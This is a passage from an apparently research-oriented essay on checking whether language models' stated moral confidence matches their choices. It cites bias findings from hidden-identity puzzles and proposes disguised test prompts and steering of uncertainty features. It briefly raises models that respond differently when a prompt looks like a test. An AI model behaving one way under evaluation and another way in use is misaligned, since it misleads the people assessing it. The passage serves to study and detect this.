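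Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, offer a way to check for a narrow match. They gave models everyday dilemmas involving a person. The prompt either stated the person's race and gender, as in a typical fairness test, or hid them in a logic puzzle. When models had to work out the person's identity, decisions against that person rose by 4.4 percentage points, while decisions in their favour rose by only 0.9. The difference remained when the team counted only correctly solved puzzles. But a few models shifted in the opposite direction, and solving a puzzle might itself affect a decision.

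For moral confidence, the researcher could place the same promise in a long email exchange the model has to handle, without mentioning ethics or probability. The model's choice should still switch at about the same stakes as in the plain version. If it switches at 1.5 only when the prompt looks like a moral uncertainty test, the match is probably a trained response to such tests.

Changing a model's internal activity would provide stronger evidence than watching its behaviour. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) amplified 20 internal features associated with uncertainty in the small model Qwen3-4B, which made its answers sound less certain, especially about improbable events. This shows that the features affect wording, but it doesn't show whether they affect decisions. Kumaran's result on factual questions goes further, because changing activity associated with verbal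 confidence also changed how often Gemma 4 withheld an answer.

A moral version could start with a model whose stated confidence is 0.9 and whose choice switches at 9. The researcher would turn up the uncertainty features until the stated confidence falls to 0.6, then repeat the stakes experiment. If the switch moves to about 1.5, the same internal state influences both the stated confidence and the choice. If it stays at 9, the features change only the stated confidence. The researcher would also have to check that the model doesn't become equally hesitant about simple sums, because a general increase in caution could move the switch without lowering the model's confidence about the promise.
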